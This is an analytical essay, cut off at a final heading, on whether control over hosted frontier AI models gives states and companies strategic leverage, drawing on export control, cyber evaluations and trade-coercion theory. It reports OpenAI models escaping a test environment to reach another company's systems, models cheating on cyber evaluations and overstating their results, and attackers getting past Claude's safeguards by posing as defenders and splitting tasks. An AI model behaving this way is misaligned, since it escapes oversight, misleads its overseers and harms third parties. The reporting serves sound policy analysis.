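# Does control over access to a dual-use AI capability confer strategic leverage?

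## Background: models, access and leverage

A few companies, almost all of them in the United States or China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the world uses those models over the internet, on terms the companies set. The same model can find a software flaw and either repair it or exploit it to break in, so who may use the model matters to governments as well as to customers. In June 2026 an order from the United States Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models for every user in the world. A company or state with that kind of control may hold strategic leverage over those who rely on the models, depending on what they would lose without access, what alternatives they have, and how quickly they could switch.

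### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose the label within months. To make one, a developer runs huge quantities of text, code and images through a very large network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers step by step until the output is useful. The final numbers are the model's weights. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model.

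Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a request through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and gets back an answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* classifies 95 notable models from 2025 by how they were released. Of these, 45 came out through an API, more than by any other route.

A provider of hosted access keeps control that sellers of most other technologies give up. It can read the traffic, cap it, swap the model behind the interface for a weaker one, or drop the customer. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with a fighter aircraft, which changes little after delivery. The manufacturer can withhold spare parts or refuse to sell more aircraft, and both threats have worked on air forces, but neither immediately grounds the aircraft already delivered.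 The provider of a hosted model can cut off access in the middle of a task. The customer may have rebuilt its software development or security monitoring around the model, so the provider's power to interrupt grows with the customer's reliance.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to cut off its users. It can decline to publish the next version, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Not everyone can run a published model, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Many users will therefore rent a published model from a cloud company, which can cut them off even though the publisher cannot. Their dependence is a matter of who runs the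 servers as well as whether the weights are public.

### What counts as leverage

Leverage is the ability to make another actor do what it otherwise would not. It requires a holder, the company or state that decides who may use the capability, and a target that changes its behavior because of what the holder might do.

Advantage is different from leverage. A state whose engineers patch their networks faster than anyone else's, or whose intelligence service breaks into foreign networks more easily, benefits whether or not other governments change their behaviour. Much export policy aims at advantage in this sense. A government that withholds advanced chips to slow a rival's progress can achieve that goal without offering to restore access in return for a concession. An advantage becomes leverage only when the holder attaches a demand to it, or when the target starts to restrain its behaviour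 in anticipation of one.

Restricting a product for safety also differs from using access as leverage, though the two are harder to tell apart in practice. A developer may hold back a model because strangers could use it to hack into hospitals. As a rough test, the restriction is about safety if a better safeguard on the model would restore access, and it is leverage if a foreign government would have to drop a tax. Many cases fall between the two. Chicago Policy Review argues that Washington should treat revocation as an emergency safeguard rather than a routine instrument of leverage, but it also proposes that allies who receive the better models should commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting and limits on passing the technology on. That proposal uses access as leverage to improve safety, so a single decision can involve both. A pure safety measure may also have unintended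 coercive effects, because foreign customers who see a model withdrawn learn that it can happen again.

A holder might turn an AI capability into leverage in two ways. Leverage by withholding comes from denying, or threatening to deny, a capability the target wants to use. For example, a hypothetical producing country could threaten to cut off an ally's banks from their best security tool unless the ally changes a law. Leverage by threat of use comes from threatening to use the capability against the target. The same country could threaten to use it to attack an adversary's power grid unless the adversary pulls back its troops.

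Withholding access to a model puts pressure on its customers, who are mostly friends. A rival that never had access can lose only the prospect of getting it. Threatening to attack with the model can work even on a target that has never used it, as long as the target is vulnerable to such an attack. If the target obtains its own copy of the weights, withholding them achieves nothing, but the threat of attack is weakened only to the extent that the copy helps the target defend itself.

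### Export control and dual use

Export control laws require a licence to transfer certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. They mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used these controls to keep computers, semiconductors and machine tools from the Soviet bloc. The American rules now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, trace how these rules were extended to AI in stages. In October 2022, the United States tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added the weights of closed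 models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the underlying authority. The Commerce Department can also act without a general rule by sending an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. In June 2026, it used such a letter for the first time to control access to a model already in service.

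The legal category of dual use fits cyber capability awkwardly because it distinguishes civilian from military uses. For a model that can find software flaws, the distinction that matters is between defence and attack, and civilians do both. A hospital's technicians fix flaws, for example, while a criminal gang exploits them. The term "dual-use capability" is therefore broader than the legal category and covers any capability that serves civilian or defensive ends and also serves attack.

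### The actors

Developers train the models and are the first to decide who may use them. They are overwhelmingly in the private sector. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies working alone produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and China's Alibaba with 11.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, five American technology groups (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also develop their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied largely on other companies' chips, although Epoch AI notes reports that both want to invest in their own. A hosted model can therefore depend on two firms, its developer and the owner of the chips it runs on, and each can interrupt the service and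 is answerable to a government.

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish producer states, which host frontier developers, from dependent states, which use models from abroad. In practice, the producer states are the United States and China, and all other countries are dependent to varying degrees. France, home of the developer Mistral, is less exposed than a country with no developer. Producer states are not self-sufficient either, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Rivals are the states and companies that compete with a holder at or near the frontier. China is a rival to the United States, a target of its controls, and a possible alternative supplier to countries that Washington might want to pressure.

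### How concentrated compute and models are

The United States and China are usually said to have 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat this figure, citing the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in April 2026. The index's main page, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, takes the number from a June 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. In that analysis, Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the large banks of chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15%.

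The 90% figure dates from the spring of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the underlying study, gives both percentages as shares of its own dataset, which Epoch AI estimated covered only 10–20% of global cluster performance. Epoch AI thought the distribution was broadly representative. It has since retired the dataset.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, that uses customs records to track chips. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The combined share is below the earlier 90%, but the methods differ too much for this to be evidence of a decline. The American share is five times the Chinese share in the older estimate and about seven times in the newer one.

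The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, around a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include those and estimates a total of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, accurate only to within a factor of ten. That would be about a sixth of the world total of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports, though the two counts differ in method and probably in date.

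The gap in models is much narrower. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Epoch AI's staff selected the models, so the list is not exhaustive, and a model with authors in two countries counts for both. Using a public leaderboard, CNAS finds that companies in the two producer states built virtually all of the top-ranked models.

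The best American model's lead depends heavily on the measure. Stanford HAI put its lead over the best Chinese model at 2.7% in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) explains that this figure rests on scores from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote: 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The 39-point difference is more informative. Under the standard formula for such ratings, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), the American model would win about 56 comparisons in 100. That is close to parity in user preference, which is a poor guide to skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of that skill in which Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models by a wide margin. Estimates of lag, the time by which a rival or substitute trails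 the frontier, therefore need to specify a measure, and the relevant one for leverage is performance on the task the target cares about.

Woodward and Rogoyski see this concentration as a chokepoint, meaning a point that others must pass through and that one actor can close. This is right for hosted American models taken alone. But the 90 per cent share combines two rival producers, and a dependent state that loses access to one may still be able to turn to the other. Each producer therefore has less power over third parties than the combined share suggests, except where it has a capability that the other lacks.

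Control over access to a capability should therefore confer leverage only to the extent that several conditions hold at the same time. The first three apply to both withholding access and threatening use, while the last three apply mainly to withholding access.

- **Need:** the capability can help or hurt the target enough to be worth a concession.
- **Means:** the holder can actually withhold the capability, or can make a believable threat to use it.
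- **Command:** someone has the authority to give the order, and those who run the model carry it out.
- **Few leaks:** the target cannot steal the weights, or get much of the same ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the controlled one.
- **Few substitutes:** the target's fallback, the best alternative it has if access ends, is markedly worse for the task in question.
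- **Slow exit:** the target cannot end its dependence before the pressure takes effect.

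## Why the same model can be a tool and a weapon

In software security, a frontier model uses largely the same skills to defend a target as to attack it. A holder that restricts offensive use therefore tends to restrict defensive use as well.

### One flaw, two uses

Suppose a model examines the code of a web browser with hundreds of millions of users. It finds a place where the browser fails to check incoming data, and it constructs an input that makes the browser crash there, which proves that the flaw is real. If the browser's maker is running the model, its engineers write a correction, or patch, and send it to users. An intruder running the same model would keep the flaw secret and develop the crash into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine. Until the maker learns of the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

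Until the program crashes, the maker and the intruder do the same work. They differ in their purpose and in whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Companies often hire outsiders to break into their networks, and these testers do much the same things as intruders. After the crash, the work differs because a patch and an exploit are different pieces of code, so a provider could in principle help with one and refuse the other. But defenders often have to partly develop an exploit themselves, because busy maintainers want proof before acting on a report. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Cyber Challenge, a United States government contest for defensive systems, dealt with this by giving points for an input that triggered a flaw as well as for a patch that repaired it.

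Google has reported cases of AI being used for both defense and attack. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes how the company's flaw-hunting agent, Big Sleep, used a lead from Google's intelligence staff to find a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers knew about. Walker says Google cut off the attack before it began, but SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that the company would not explain how. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* covers a case Google announced in May 2026, in which a criminal group built a zero-day exploit and planned to use it on a mass scale. Google believes the group had help from AI, and says it stopped that attack too. Both accounts come from a company that sells AI and security products, but they are consistent with the results of controlled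 tests.

### What models have done in attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An AI agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The full attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and reports a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

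Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions in ten attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily produce a rise from three to six. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that the April version had never completed, in three of ten attempts.

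These networks were easier to attack than most real ones because they had no active defenders or security software, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports on a separate set of simulated networks from June. Frontier agents completed a fair share of the tasks, but their results varied from run to run, and they missed hidden ways in and set off honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to catch intruders. The scores themselves are also in some doubt, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

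A modest success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. Near that price, three successes in ten is enough for a criminal who can try thousands of companies. It is much less useful to an intelligence service that wants to enter one particular ministry unnoticed, and the Centre found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

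The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

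Anthropic inferred that share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and no outsider has the data to check it. The company also reports failures that it had no obvious reason to invent. The model's output often overstated its results. It included passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to verify everything. The group relied mainly on open-source tools that security testers use every day. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and have not broken into networks with sound basic security.

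The operators got past Claude's safeguards by telling it they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked like routine technical work. If their story had been true, many of the same requests would have been legitimate. Anthropic's investigators then used Claude to analyse the data the attack had left behind.

A model can also go from tool to weapon without a hostile user. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models taking a security test with reduced safeguards escaped what the company believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI intended to test its models, but it had no authority over the systems they entered.

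### What models have done in defence

The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest public test of the defensive side. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Zhang and colleagues report that in the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects drawn from real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that those flaws would not be in any model's training data.

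DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. The combined totals overstate what any one system could do, and the organisers had provided test programs that gave the systems a place to start. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source, so an intruder can download them as easily as a hospital can, and use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

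AI models found many more software flaws in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 flaws that the model had identified, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, so the model added speed and volume. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly regarded AI-written bug reports as junk.

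Outsiders have been more sceptical. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details while almost none of the flaws have patches. VulnCheck, a security company, found false positives among the findings and notes that Claude itself had scored their severity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 findings that Anthropic had passed to open-source projects by 22 May, of which 97 (6%) had confirmed patches. The patch count evidently leaves out many of the fixes organisations made to their own code, since Mozilla's alone exceed it. Still, Anthropic agrees with its critics that the delay comes after flaws are found, and says that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

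The delay in patching favours the attacker. An intruder with one exploitable flaw can use it the same day, while a maintainer has to confirm the report, write a patch that breaks nothing else and wait for users to install it. The delay also limits how much a defender gains from access to a model. A ministry with nobody to act on the model's findings loses little when the holder cuts off its access, however good the model is.

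### Why biology is different so far

Researchers use laboratory methods for making viruses in vaccine and gene-therapy research, but someone who wanted to cause an outbreak could use them too. A language model can explain the methods to either. Unlike a software attack, though, making a virus requires manual work, equipment and practice, and the best available experiment suggests that explanation alone did not help beginners much in 2025.

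*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and frontier models with their safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with model access completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

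With only nine completions, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. There were some signs that the models helped. More people in the group with models reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

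The models in the trial are more than a year old, and the result may not hold for their successors. The trial also tested beginners, whereas a government that wanted a biological weapon would employ trained scientists. The result is therefore relevant to whether restricting a model keeps amateurs from doing harm, but hardly relevant to whether one state could use a model to threaten another. For now, the case for treating a general-purpose model as a weapon rests mostly on evidence from software rather than biology.

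### Electricity, bombs and small models

Some scholars think the comparison with weapons is misleading. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has likened AI to electricity rather than to a bomb, as have Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. They see it as a general-purpose technology whose military effects come gradually, as people in factories, supply depots and headquarters learn to use it. On this view, a country gains more from having many people who can apply the technology well than from being the first to own the best version. A few months' lead in models would then confer little power, and a government that kept the best model to itself might slow the wider adoption that would have strengthened it.

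The comparison with electricity weakens the case for leverage by threat of use more than the case for leverage by withholding. A country doesn't give in to a neighbour for having a better power station, but it may have to listen to that neighbour's demands if it buys electricity from it. As the technology spreads, a cut-off becomes harder to target because it affects hospitals and exporters as well as the government, and the seller loses customers. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, a June 2026 article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Straits Times, reports Anthropic's statement that 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States.

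Another objection accepts that AI can be a weapon but doubts that frontier models are the ones that matter. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly treats the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. They point to Ukraine, whose forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to identify the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Frontier model developers could not stop either of these uses by revoking an account.

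Their examples concern recognising objects on a battlefield, a narrow task that small models do well. Breaking into a network is a broader task, and the evidence is mixed. Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and relied on careful engineering around mid-range ones. That suggests a good team can find and repair many flaws without frontier models. Long attacks seem to depend more on the model. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than the next best model. Control over frontier models is therefore probably worth most where an attack needs long stretches of unsupervised work, and least where a cheap specialised system will do.

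Gupta and Reddie also propose a definition of weaponisation that shows how hard the legal line is to draw. It covers both deliberate harmful use and any system able to cause such harm, whatever its developer intended. A model that can produce zero-day exploits would count as weaponised even while Mozilla was using it to repair Firefox. A regulator who applied the definition strictly would therefore control defensive uses of the model as well as harmful ones.

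### What a holder withholds

The Trump administration's order of June 2026 was, according to *The Economist*, a reaction to a supposed way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models that might have let users hack computers or make biological weapons. When Anthropic switched the models off in response, businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access, including for defensive work.

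Safeguards could reduce this side effect if they allowed patching and refused intrusion. It is easier to check whether a customer has authority over a system. A provider can confirm that a customer is a bank and let it test the bank's own network. Anthropic selects its Glasswing partners in roughly this way, and in June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Such checks work less well for open-source code, because anyone may lawfully search a copy for flaws, and those flaws also exist on other people's machines. In biology, developers may be able to remove some of the danger from the model itself. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, though further training might undo it. Where the harmful use can't be separated from the beneficial one, the holder has to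 supply both or neither.

A holder could also supply an older model. *The Economist* expects a hierarchy in which the United States keeps the best models, allies get the next best and everyone else gets a deliberately weakened version. It warns that small differences could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, because an attacker with version 5 may be able to break in through a single flaw that a defender with version 4 can't find.

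How much a defender gains from a newer model depends on the share of flaws the defender can repair in time. If the attacker's model finds A flaws, the defender's finds D of the same flaws, and the defender repairs a share r of those in time, A − rD flaws remain open. Suppose the attacker has version 5, which finds 92 flaws in a system, including all 90 that version 4 finds. A defender who repairs everything has two open flaws with version 4 and none with version 5. A defender who repairs half has 47 with version 4 and 46 with version 5, so the upgrade barely helps. Losing access to every model would be far worse for this second defender, because all 92 flaws would stay open.

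The threat of being left with an older model should therefore worry a well-run bank more than a neglected ministry. Even for the bank, the danger in any one program may be temporary. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that the browser's flaws are finite and that defenders can finally find them all, although new code will bring new ones. The danger also depends on who else has version 5. If the holder keeps it from attackers as well as allies, only the holder itself, a thief or a rival developer that has caught up could use a model that capable against a defender with version 4.

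## What withholding a capability can extract

A holder can demand more from a well-run bank than from a neglected ministry because the bank would lose more if it were cut off. That loss limits what the holder can demand, since a target will refuse anything that would hurt it more than the cut-off. Most of the theory about this loss, and about how much of it a holder can turn into a concession, comes from the study of trade and finance. The theory applies fairly well to AI, except that AI models and their substitutes improve much faster than oil fields or payment systems.

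### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade benefits both sides, but a government that can interrupt it has power over a partner that would suffer without it. That power is greatest when the partner gains a lot from the trade, cannot easily switch to someone else, and would lose more than the country that breaks it off. In the 1930s, Germany accounted for much of the foreign trade of several small countries in south-eastern Europe, while each accounted for little of Germany's.

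A software company is dependent in Hirschman's sense if it searches its code for flaws every day with one hosted model, has no comparable supplier and brings in a tiny part of the provider's revenue. Spending the same amount on the model to draft a newsletter would not make a company dependent.

Recent work in economics tries to measure the elements of Hirschman's account. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) treats power as the ability to do asymmetric damage, and allows buyers to substitute among suppliers of each input. It finds that removing the trade imbalance between two countries hardly changes which of them has power over the other, so a country that buys far more AI than it sells is not necessarily the weaker side. In *International Power* (2025), Liu and Yang calculate a coercer's expected leverage from the share of the target's imports that it supplies, giving more weight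 to goods that are hard to replace, and allow the target to retaliate. Taiwan, for example, buys American models, but American developers need chips from TSMC. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that Washington now has to defend itself against other powers that have chokepoints of their own.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", which the economist Barry Eichengreen recalls in an article on interest.co.nz, whereby a country can use trade to stockpile what it needs and to move its purchases towards reliable partners. A user cannot stockpile hosted access, but after a cut-off it keeps some of what the access produced, such as software repairs.

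In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman wrote that he had paid too little attention in the book to how dependence might undo itself. A small country that relies on a large one thinks about the relationship constantly, while the large one has other concerns, so the small country may work harder to end the dependence than the large one does to maintain it.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, considered networks that connect many countries. They argue that such networks tend to become centralised because new users join where others already are and large operators have lower costs. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that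 wants to leave has to persuade the banks it deals with to leave as well.

A state with authority over such a hub can deny others use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can observe what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. For either effect, the state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to make use of it. If the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, those states may have to act together.

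Jurisdiction alone doesn't give a state the power to deny others access, as the internet shows. Much of the internet's traffic and many of its largest companies were under American jurisdiction, and the US government could require those companies to hand over information. But it had encouraged the industry to regulate itself since the 1990s, and as of 2019 it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States could use the internet for surveillance but couldn't block others from using it.

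The United States has jurisdiction over the leading companies outside China that offer hosted models, and the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 suggests that it also has an institution that can deny access to them. However, Anthropic switched the two models off for American users too, so the letter is stronger evidence that Washington can stop a service than that it can deny the service to a particular country.

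Users can also leave an AI model more easily than the comparison with SWIFT suggests. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodity markets from their argument, because many suppliers compete in them and nobody needs a shared network. AI models fall somewhere between a commodity and a payment system. Few companies train them because training is so expensive. But a bank that changes its model only has to rewrite its own tools and repeat its own security checks, and other banks don't have to change theirs. A rival supplier can therefore win customers one at a time, which a rival to SWIFT cannot easily do.

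The panopticon effect also applies to hosted models, because the provider can read users' requests. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign of September 2025 this way. This information gives the holder an advantage rather than leverage, although it can help the holder work out which threat would hurt most. It also gives the holder a reason to hesitate before cutting off a user, because the provider would no longer see what that user is doing.

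*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper about Hungary's battery industry, argues that a chokepoint exists only where there is a single route and it is under foreign control, and that keeping several routes open reduces efficiency. This all-or-nothing test for a chokepoint is too crude for AI models, because a user with several suppliers may still suffer badly from losing the best one.

### What a cut-off costs

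*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a "hegemon", a country that threatens to deny foreign firms the inputs it controls unless they do as it asks. A firm complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing and losing the inputs. The hegemon's combined demands, whether for money, trade restrictions or political concessions, therefore cannot harm the firm more than the cut-off would.

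To estimate the loss, they assume that a user combines inputs from different suppliers and can replace one with another, at a price. The ease of replacement is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price reduces purchases from it, relative to the others, by about 2%. A higher σ means easier replacement. Applied to AI, the cost P of a given amount of useful AI work is

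P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ reflects how useful its models are. Let s be the share of the user's AI spending that goes to the holder. In this formula, the holder's term makes up exactly the share s of the sum, so removing it leaves 1 − s. With σ above 1, the cost after a cut-off, divided by the cost before it, is

P(after) / P(before) = (1 / (1 − s))^(1/(σ−1))

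The log of the cost rises by −ln(1 − s)/(σ − 1), assuming the user reallocates its spending optimally among the remaining suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, and warn that such numbers are hard to estimate. They give no figure for AI, so the table covers a range.

| Holder's share of AI spending | Rise in cost if σ = 6 | Rise in cost if σ = 2 | Rise in cost if σ = 1.78 |
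|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 43% | 58% |
| 60% | 20% | 150% | 224% |
| 80% | 38% | 400% | 687% |
| 90% | 58% | 900% | 1,814% |

If a user spends 60% of its AI budget on one provider, the harm from being cut off depends on how closely other models can substitute for that provider's. The user's spending is therefore a poor measure of its exposure without an assessment of how well the alternatives would do the same job.

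The cost also rises much faster than the share. If σ is 2, a holder with 90% of the market can multiply the user's costs by ten, but a holder with 80% only by five. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market may be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. That conclusion depends on their assumption that prices stay constant when the target switches suppliers, which is reasonable for one ministry or one small country. If all of Europe lost American models on the same day, the remaining suppliers would run short of chips to serve the new customers, and their prices would rise.

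The relevant market share depends on who makes the threat. Suppose three American companies each receive 30% of a country's AI spending and a Chinese company receives 10%. With σ at 2, one American company can raise costs by 43% by withholding access, while a government that can command all three can raise them by 900%. Clayton and colleagues similarly distinguish the United States alone from a coalition with its allies, which often controls more than 80 or 90% of the foreign financial services a target uses.

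Domestic suppliers reduce the exposure. Suppose half of a user's AI spending goes to domestic models and the holder supplies 60% of the other half. The paper assumes that the elasticity between domestic and foreign inputs is half the elasticity between foreign ones, σ. A cut-off then raises the user's costs by 9% if σ is 6 and by 58% if σ is 2. When everything comes from abroad, the increases are 20% and 150%.

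A large rise in the cost of AI may cause only a small loss to the business as a whole. Under the paper's main calibration, a 1% rise in a firm's total costs reduces its profits by about 4%. If a firm spends 2% of its budget on AI, all of it abroad, losing a holder with a 60% share reduces profits by about 7% if σ is 2 and 1.5% if σ is 6. Calculating the loss from AI spending probably understates it in cybersecurity. A bank's AI bill doesn't include the break-ins that the model prevents, and a single break-in could cost more than years of subscriptions. The holder's share of total AI spending can also hide a dependence in one task, since the bank may buy 60% of its AI services from the holder but rely on it entirely for finding flaws.

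### How long the loss lasts

The formula holds the user's alternatives fixed. Clayton and colleagues intend it for the medium run, which is long enough for firms to rearrange their purchases but too short for a country to build a new financial system. Alternatives to a frontier model may improve a good deal in that time.

Suppose access to the holder's model is worth $100 a month to a user and the fallback is worth $80. A cut-off initially costs the user $20 a month. If the holder's model doesn't improve but the fallback's monthly value rises by $4 each month, the loss shrinks steadily to zero over five months and totals ½ × $20 × 5 = $50.

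A risk-neutral user, which cares only about the average outcome, expects to lose 25 if it puts the chance of a cut-off at one half, so it will concede at most 25 to remove the threat. The holder can extract less if it delays. If it waits three months before making the threat, the gap is down to 8 and will close in another two months. The total loss from a cut-off is then 8, so at the same odds the holder can get at most 4.

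If the holder's model also improves by 4 a month, it will be worth 120 when the fallback reaches 100 after five months. Losing access would then leave the user worse off by 20 every month, or 240 over a year. At even odds of losing access, the user would give up as much as 10 a month for as long as the threat lasts. The holder can therefore maintain its leverage by continuing to improve its model, whereas leverage over a fixed capability decays.

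In the second case, the gap is the lag multiplied by the value of a month's progress, so a five-month lag at 4 a month makes a gap of 20. The gap shrinks if the fallback's developers catch up or if the user stops benefiting from progress, as a ministry with a backlog of unrepaired flaws would. The lag differs from task to task.

The example leaves out the cost of switching, which a user pays once no matter how quickly the fallback improves. If rebuilding the user's tools costs 15, the loss in the first case rises from 50 to 65. A user can do some of that work in advance, which reduces the holder's leverage by roughly the cost of the work done.

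In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare relying on foreign models to using borrowed aircraft carriers or airfields, which the lender can take back. They propose measuring a country's sovereignty by the domestic share of its AI computing power and of the frontier models available to it in each generation. Separating the generations helps because the frontier moves, and a country with several models of its own may have none of the latest. They call the measure notional, and it omits how well an older generation can substitute for the newest, so two countries with the same score could face very different losses if they lost access to foreign models.

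### What the threat costs the holder

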